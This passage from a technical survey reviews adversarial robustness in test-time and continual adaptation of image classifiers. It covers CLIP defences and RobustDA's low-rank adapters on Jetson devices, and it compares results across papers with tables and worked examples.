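ATAC keeps less than a tenth of its robust accuracy under the stronger attack. AGC also corrects features using altered views, so it may be vulnerable in the same way, but its evaluation includes no such attack. An attacker who knows about the strong-noise gate could try to keep the features' movement below 0.85 so that the image reaches undefended CLIP. Similarly, an attacker who fools a detector can send an image to clean mode. RITA's stored features are another possible target, because one user's images can influence predictions for the next user.

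Results also vary between papers when the attacker does not know about the defence. Malik and colleagues measured 69.7% robust accuracy for TTC, while Li and colleagues measured 4.3%, although both used ViT-L/14, 100-step PGD, a budget of 4/255 and the same eight datasets. The two groups used versions of CLIP trained on different data, but it is unclear whether this explains the gap.

### Many datasets and domain shift

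Testing on pets, aircraft, textures and satellite images shows that a defence works for many tasks. But the classes change along with the images, so this doesn't test domain shift in the usual sense. A low score on aircraft may mean that CLIP can't tell the aircraft types apart, regardless of the weather or camera.

ImageNet and its variants are a closer test of domain shift, since they keep the classes and change the style or source of the photographs. Malik and colleagues tested the strong-noise gate on ImageNet and four of these variants. The gate raised the mean of natural and robust accuracy by 10.1 points with TTC, to 66.2%, and by 5.5 points with AOM, to 67.6%. Because the mean weights the two accuracies equally, it can't show how the shift affects each. Fog or a new sensor might also change how far noise moves the embeddings of natural images. A fixed threshold would then give the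 wrong result for more of those images, as TTC's threshold does on ImageNet.

Research on test-time adaptation more generally also relies on narrow measures. *The Illusion of Progress?* (2025) introduces TTA-VLM, a benchmark that compares 15 adaptation methods for vision-language models on 15 datasets under the same conditions. Besides accuracy, it measures robustness, stability, detection of images unlike those the model should classify, and calibration (whether predictions made with 80% confidence, for example, are right 80% of the time). Newer methods were only slightly more accurate than early ones, and higher accuracy often came with lower trustworthiness. Methods that lower entropy are particularly at risk of poor calibration because they make the model more confident whether or not its answer is right.

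## Continual adaptation on edge devices: the RobustDA experiments

*RobustDA* (Guo, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) studies a digit classifier on an edge device, a small computer close to the camera. The classifier, a small convolutional network called WideResNet-16-2, reaches 97.59% natural and 88.46% robust accuracy after adversarial training in a data centre. It then runs on an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Xavier, where it receives unlabelled images from 30 new domains and an attacker may try to make it misread a 2 as a 7. Online adaptation gives 81.38% natural accuracy in the new domains, but adding label-free adversarial training cuts this to 75.90%.

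Adversarial training is also slow. Guo and colleagues found that label-free adversarial training took 17 to 135 times as long as Tent. They give ten minutes as an example of the time a device may have for retraining. To finish in that time, the fastest version would need a device that runs Tent in at most 34 seconds, and the slowest would need one that runs it in at most 4.5 seconds. Even ordinary adaptation is demanding enough on such hardware that researchers look for ways to avoid it. *DARDA* (2024) presents a method, tested on a Jetson Nano and a Raspberry Pi 5, that needs 77% fewer backward passes than earlier methods, but it addresses image corruptions, not attacks.

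### One adapter for each domain

RobustDA keeps the original network frozen and stores what it learns in low-rank adapters. Two steps take place before deployment:

1. Train the network on natural, labelled source images.
2. Freeze it, add an adapter to each layer of the feature extractor, and train only these adapters on attacked source images. Together they form the robust adapter.

For each new domain, the device then does the following:

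1. Add a new domain adapter to every layer. Keep the robust adapter from the previous domain, and freeze the earlier domain adapters.
2. Use the stored domain adapters to make pseudo-labels for the new images.
3. Perturb the images that have confident pseudo-labels, and compute the adversarial loss.
4. Update a small pool of images that are hard to attack, and use it to compute a loss for aligning the new domain with the source.
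5. Update the new domain adapter and the robust adapter, and return to step 2 with the next batch.

After k domains, the weights of a layer are

W = W₀ + B̂Â + B₁A₁ + … + B_kA_k

where W₀ is the original matrix, B̂Â the robust adapter and B_jA_j the adapter for domain j. The device can merge these into one matrix, so classification takes no longer than before. Merging also means that natural and attacked images pass through the same model. Nobody has to choose a mode for each image, as with the two-token transformer.

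The device needs a signal when a new domain begins, which makes the problem easier than continual adaptation as Maharana and colleagues define it. If fog thickens over an hour, for example, a separate detector or an engineer would have to decide when to add an adapter.

### Keeping the adapters apart

The training loss has three parts:

L = L_AT + λ_O · L_O + λ_FA · L_FA

L_AT is the adversarial loss, L_O penalizes overlap between adapters, and L_FA aligns features across domains. In the paper's worked example for a third target domain, their values are 1.265, 279 and 1.548, and the total is 4.208, which corresponds to weights of λ_O = 0.005 and λ_FA = 1.

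The rows of A_k are the directions in a layer's input to which the new adapter responds. For every earlier adapter j, including a fixed copy of the robust one, the overlap loss averages

‖ A_j A_kᵀ ‖₁

which is the sum of the absolute dot products between the rows of the two matrices. Suppose a layer has two inputs and an earlier adapter responds to the direction (1, 0). A new adapter that responds to (0.6, 0.8) gets a penalty of 0.6, while one that responds to (0, 1) gets none. (The paper transposes the first matrix instead. With the matrix sizes it states, that product could normally reach zero only if the new adapter did nothing, so the formula here follows the stated aim.)

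A zero penalty doesn't fully protect the earlier domain. If an old image gives the layer the input (3, 0), the new adapter, which uses the direction (0, 1), doesn't affect the output. But an old image with the input (3, 1) also activates the new adapter, which may change the image's classification. The protection depends on how closely the inputs from old images stay within the directions that their own adapter uses.

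### Pseudo-labels from stored adapters

To make pseudo-labels, RobustDA switches off the robust adapter and gives each domain adapter a weight β_j:

W = W₀ + β₁B₁A₁ + … + β_kB_kA_k

RobustDA chooses the weights that minimise the entropy of the predictions, then keeps only images whose top class has a probability of at least γ. In the worked example γ is 0.95, so it discards an image with a top probability of 0.724. It then switches the robust adapter back on, perturbs each remaining image with ten PGD steps and trains the model to still predict the pseudo-label.

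A non-robust model supplies the training targets, as in the TgRA method of Bianchettin and colleagues, but RobustDA's robust adapter has already trained on labelled source images. A new domain adapter has no effect at first, so the source network alone produces the initial pseudo-labels in the first target domain. Stored adapters can help only from the second domain on.

### A pool of images that are hard to attack

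For the alignment loss, RobustDA keeps a pool of target images whose predictions change little under attack. With p(x) for the probability of the pseudo-label on image x, it scores each image by the increase in loss,

score = ln( p(x) / p(x′) ) + η · (share of the pool with the same pseudo-label)

and keeps the images with the lowest scores. If an attack lowers the probability from 98% to 90%, the first term is 0.09. If it lowers the probability to 20%, the term is 1.59, and the image probably stays out. The second term prevents one class from filling the pool. RobustDA also averages an image's new score with its old one, so that the pool changes gradually. The signs here follow the paper's explanation. Its printed formula reverses both, and keeping the lowest scores would then select the most fragile images from the most common class.

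The alignment loss compares features in two steps:

L_FA = D( pool, source images ) + D( pool, current target images )

D is the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the averages of two sets of features after a nonlinear transformation. The pool acts as a bridge between the domains. Guo and colleagues reason that the pool's images lie close to the centre of their class, so aligning other images with them should also keep the other images away from the decision boundary.

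This loss requires a small amount of source data on the device, although Guo and colleagues criticise earlier robust adaptation methods for needing source data. RobustDA would therefore not suit a hospital whose supplier cannot share any training images.

### The 30 domains

The main experiments use two tasks. The digit task combines five datasets, including MNIST and SVHN, at 32 × 32 pixels. The other task combines five datasets of objects and road signs, with 59 classes, at 224 × 224 pixels. In each task, two datasets form the source domain, and the other three supply ten random samples each. These samples are the 30 target domains, and the model adapts to them in alternation.

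By this description, the model encounters three new datasets ten times each. The fourth domain comes from the same dataset as the first, so a stored adapter already fits it well. Stored adapters would help less on a camera that passed through 30 different conditions, and its model might forget more.

### Accuracy in the new domains

Guo and colleagues compared RobustDA with 14 alternatives:

- Tent, CUA and SHOT, three adaptation methods with no defence against attack
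- each of those three combined with each of two kinds of label-free adversarial training, LFAT and PLAT
- RFA in three versions, SRoUDA, and UCAT, a later method by Zhang and colleagues, who developed CURDA

Every method started from the same weights and had the same training images and retraining time. The researchers chose the settings on the source domain, so they could tune without the target labels that DomainRobust needs.

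Averaged over these comparisons, RobustDA raised natural accuracy by 6.34% and robust accuracy by 11.41%, presumably in percentage points. Its lead over the best alternative must be smaller, because the averages include three methods that were not designed to resist attacks. The closest competitor depends on the measure. On digits, SRoUDA was usually second in robust accuracy but had the lowest natural accuracy of all, while UCAT had high natural accuracy but was less robust.

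With WideResNet-16-2 on digits, the complete RobustDA method reached 81.49% natural and 47.26% robust accuracy. Its natural accuracy is almost the same as the 81.38% from online adaptation in the opening example, so RobustDA seems to avoid the loss caused by simply adding adversarial training. But if the attacks were equally strong in both settings, the model lost much of its original robustness. In the source domain, 91% of its correct answers stayed correct under attack, compared with 58% in the new domains.

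The main comparison used PGD. Guo and colleagues also ran six other attacks on the digit task, including FGSM, FAB and Square Attack, and RobustDA was the most robust method under all six. The table shows its gains in robust accuracy.

| Comparison | VGG-11 | WideResNet-16-2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Over the unadapted model, average | 10.57 | 17.20 |
| Over the other methods, smallest gain | 3.37 | 7.41 |
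| Over the other methods, largest gain | 10.75 | 13.21 |

The ranking of the other methods depends on the network. When combined with SHOT or Tent, LFAT improved robustness more than PLAT did on VGG-11, but less than PLAT did on WideResNet-16-2.

Guo and colleagues also tested a vision transformer on PACS, Office-Home and VisDA against three of the alternatives. RobustDA was the most robust on all three datasets, while CUA came close to it in natural accuracy. These tests have fewer target domains, but the domains in PACS and Office-Home differ more clearly. On PACS, for example, the model adapts from photographs to art, sketches and cartoons. On VisDA it adapts from photographs to renderings, the easier direction in DomainRobust. VisDA has only one target domain, so RobustDA's advantage there can't come from adapters for earlier domains.

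### Time and memory on the devices

To compare speed, Guo and colleagues adjusted the number of training iterations for the other methods until their robust accuracy was similar to RobustDA's. They excluded the three undefended methods and one version of RFA, whose robust accuracy never came close to RobustDA's. RobustDA was 2.93 times as fast on the Xavier and 5.42 times as fast on the weaker Jetson Nano, and the paper gives an overall speedup of 4.09 times. RobustDA's robust accuracy was still almost 4 points higher on both devices.

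Adversarial retraining remains slow even with this improvement. Dividing the slowdown in the opening example by 4.09 suggests that RobustDA takes 4 to 33 times as long as Tent, though this is only a rough estimate because the two comparisons cover different methods. Average memory use fell by just 79 MB on the Xavier and 35 MB on the Nano. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the networks' small size and expect larger savings for a vision transformer.

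The adapters made up 3.32% of the parameters at rank 2 and 19.19% at rank 16, and natural and adversarial accuracy were both highest at rank 4. If 3.32% is the size of the adapters for one domain, rank-2 adapters for 30 domains would hold about as many parameters as the network. The merged model doesn't grow, but the device has to store the separate adapters to make pseudo-labels. Guo and colleagues suggest merging the adapters of similar domains.

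### What produces the gains

Robust pre-training cannot explain RobustDA's lead over the other methods, since all of them started from the same weights. It also doesn't fully account for RobustDA's robustness, because RobustDA was 10 to 17 points more robust than the unadapted model. But RobustDA may still depend on robust pre-training, as RFA and AutoLoRa did. Testing this would require starting RobustDA from a network without a trained robust adapter.

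Guo and colleagues first trained WideResNet-16-2 on digits with the adversarial loss alone, which gave the worst results, and then added the other parts of the method one at a time. The overlap loss raised both natural and robust accuracy considerably. Feature alignment raised natural accuracy but lowered robust accuracy, and scoring the images in the pool improved both. In a separate test, performance changed little for values of λ_O from 0.005 to 0.5 but dropped sharply when λ_O was reduced to 0.0005.

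These results are good evidence that separating the domains helps. The evidence that separating natural from robust knowledge helps is weaker, because the adversarial loss updates both the domain adapter and the robust adapter. A direct test would compare the separate adapters with a single adapter per domain that has the same total number of parameters and is trained with the same losses.

Better pseudo-labels probably contribute too. Raising the confidence threshold γ from 0.65 to 0.95 improved both natural and adversarial accuracy, and Guo and colleagues list label quality among the reasons for RobustDA's robustness and speed. They could measure this contribution by running PLAT or SRoUDA with RobustDA's pseudo-labels.

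The pool seems to have a smaller effect. The two-step version gave 1.42 points more robust accuracy than ordinary alignment by maximum mean discrepancy, and about the same natural accuracy.

Guo and colleagues also measured accuracy on all earlier domains before and after the model adapted to a new one, and found no significant drop in either natural or robust accuracy. They attribute this to the overlap loss, but the repeated datasets could also explain it, since training on the fourth domain refreshes what the model learned from the first.

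### Attacks on the finished model and on retraining

Between retraining sessions, RobustDA's merged model is an ordinary fixed network, so white-box PGD is a reasonable test of it. Unlike many defences for CLIP, it has no test-time optimisation that an attack could overlook. The robust accuracies may still be somewhat too high, because Guo and colleagues used 20 PGD steps on the digit images but only 10 on the larger ones, and they reported each attack separately. If the model misclassifies only the first of two images under FAB and only the second under PGD, its accuracy is 50% under each attack but 0% on a combined score like AutoAttack's.

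All seven attacks also search for the same kind of perturbation, one with a limit on the change to each pixel, so they don't show how RobustDA handles other kinds.

An attacker could also interfere with retraining, which these experiments don't test. Suppose the attacker submits an image of a 2 with changes large enough that the model classifies it as a 7 with high confidence, even after PGD. The image passes the confidence threshold, and adversarial training then trains the model to predict the wrong label robustly. Its low score also puts it in the pool, where it can affect many later updates. Monitoring might miss this if the attacker targets individual images from different classes, as Nguyen and Nguyen do, instead of a whole class. Koziak and Guo note that relatively few studies examine adaptation to attacked streams.

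Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of RobustDA or a report from a working deployment. The Beijing Institute of Technology's entry for the Guo and colleagues paper lists one citation. Related work on edge devices continues, but most of it does not consider adversarial attacks. For example, *Towards Robust Edge Model Adaptation via Elastic Architecture Search* also inserts low-rank adapters into a frozen network, but its stated aim is to handle changing data on devices with different computing capacities.

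### When the attacks change

RobustDA assumes that the images change and the type of attack stays the same. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) studies the reverse case, in which the images and labels stay the same but the defender learns of new kinds of attack after deployment. The defender may accept a higher loss for a limited period after each discovery, but must then recover without losing robustness to earlier attacks.

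They prove a bound on how differently two attacks can affect a model. With h(x) for the model's output scores before they become probabilities,

loss under attack 1 − loss under attack 2 ≤ M · average of ( d₁(x) + d₂(x) ) + gap

where d₁(x) and d₂(x) are the furthest distances that each attack can move h(x), M limits how fast the loss changes with the scores, and the gap shrinks with more images. If neither attack can move the scores far, neither can do much more damage than the other. Dai and colleagues therefore add a penalty to adversarial training,

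λ · max over x′ of ‖ h(x′) − h(x) ‖₂

which resembles the agreement term in TRADES, with a Euclidean distance in place of KL.

The main experiment starts with a network trained on CIFAR-10 against an ℓ2 attack, then introduces three more attacks in turn: StAdv, which distorts the image spatially; an ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 8/255; and ReColor, which shifts colours. The last column shows the share of images that the network classifies correctly under all four attacks.

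| Training | Natural | ℓ2 | StAdv | ℓ∞ | ReColor | All four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ℓ2 only | 91.2% | 69.7% | 2.1% | 28.4% | 44.9% | 1.2% |
| ℓ2 only, with penalty | 89.4% | 69.8% | 48.2% | 34.0% | 65.5% | 31.3% |
| Then StAdv | 80.9% | 45.5% | 54.5% | 6.1% | 42.0% | 5.9% |
| Then StAdv, with penalty | 87.2% | 62.2% | 61.5% | 21.4% | 70.9% | 21.1% |
| Full sequence, newest attack only | 90.4% | 66.5% | 3.9% | 29.6% | 69.0% | 2.5% |
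| Full sequence, one known attack per batch, with penalty | 87.6% | 68.1% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 72.4% | 34.9% |
| Full sequence, worst known attack per image | 83.6% | 66.2% | 57.5% | 37.8% | 69.3% | 36.0% |

Training only on the newest attack makes the model less robust to earlier ones. For instance, robustness to the ℓ2 attack falls by 24 points after StAdv training without the penalty, and by 8 points with it. In the first row, a model that withstands 70% of ℓ2 attacks withstands only 2% of StAdv attacks, so results on seven attacks with one type of budget are limited evidence of robustness.

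Most of the robustness comes from the first stage. With the penalty, the model correctly classifies 31.3% of images under all four attacks before it has trained on three of those attacks, and later updates add less than 4 points. The penalty also nearly doubles initial training time, from 8.7 to 17.2 hours. Over the whole sequence, the last two methods in the table take about 27 hours each, and the one without the penalty is slightly more robust to all four attacks. The penalised method has 4 points more natural accuracy, and its final update takes 3.4 hours instead of 8.5, though that is still far longer than a ten-minute retraining window.

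Training from scratch on the worst of the four attacks took 61 hours and reached 37.4% on the combined measure. On CIFAR-100 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet, training from scratch worked better than the sequence of updates, so Dai and colleagues leave open which approach is best.

### When the classes change

Mi, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robust Memory-Based Continual Learner*, study models that learn new classes over time. They divide CIFAR-10 into five tasks of two classes each and train the model on the tasks in sequence, with true labels. They use experience replay, in which a small memory holds images from earlier tasks and the trainer mixes them into later batches.

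Adversarial training makes the model forget old classes faster. With 200 stored images, accuracy on natural images from earlier tasks fell an average of 60 points from its peak after ordinary training and 81 points after adversarial training. Mi and colleagues attribute this to the cross-entropy loss, which pushes down the score of each wrong class in proportion to its probability. Suppose a model that has learned cars is now learning dogs. If it gives a natural picture of a dog a 5% probability of "car" and the attacked copy 40%, the attacked copy pushes the "car" score down eight times as hard.

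Their remedy has two parts. One subtracts a constant from the scores of old classes when computing the loss. In the example, subtracting 2 from the "car" score lowers its probability from 40% to 8%, which weakens the push. The other stores only images on which fewer than five of ten PGD steps succeeded. The table gives natural accuracy and then robust accuracy under 20-step PGD, with the model choosing among all ten classes.

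| Training | 200 stored images | 5,120 stored images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replay, no adversarial training | 48.8 / 0.3% | 83.3 / 0.1% |
| Replay with adversarial training | 28.2 / 17.9% | 61.9 / 27.3% |
| The same with the remedy | 35.7 / 18.4% | 64.3 / 31.3% |
| Replay with TRADES | 22.4 / 15.7% | 20.4 / 16.3% |
| The same with the remedy | 43.3 / 19.9% | 39.8 / 23.1% |

Adversarial training on all ten classes at once gave 79.3% natural and 50.9% robust accuracy, so learning them in sequence is still much worse. Raising the number of stored images from 200 to 5,120 added 34 points of natural accuracy and 9 of robust accuracy to plain adversarial training, while the remedy added at most 8 and 4. For a device with little storage, the number of images it can store may therefore matter more than the training method.

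Mi and colleagues also blame "gradient obfuscation", because the gradients of their sequentially trained model point in different directions from those of a model trained on everything at once. But gradients can differ this way without misleading an attack. For the model with adversarial training and 200 stored images, accuracy fell only from 17.9% under PGD to 16.9% under AutoAttack, so PGD missed few of the adversarial examples that the stronger attack found.

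Like RobustDA's pool, their rule for choosing stored images favours images that are hard to attack. In TRADES training with 200 stored images, adding this rule to the score adjustment raised robust accuracy by 1.2 points and lowered natural accuracy by 0.4.
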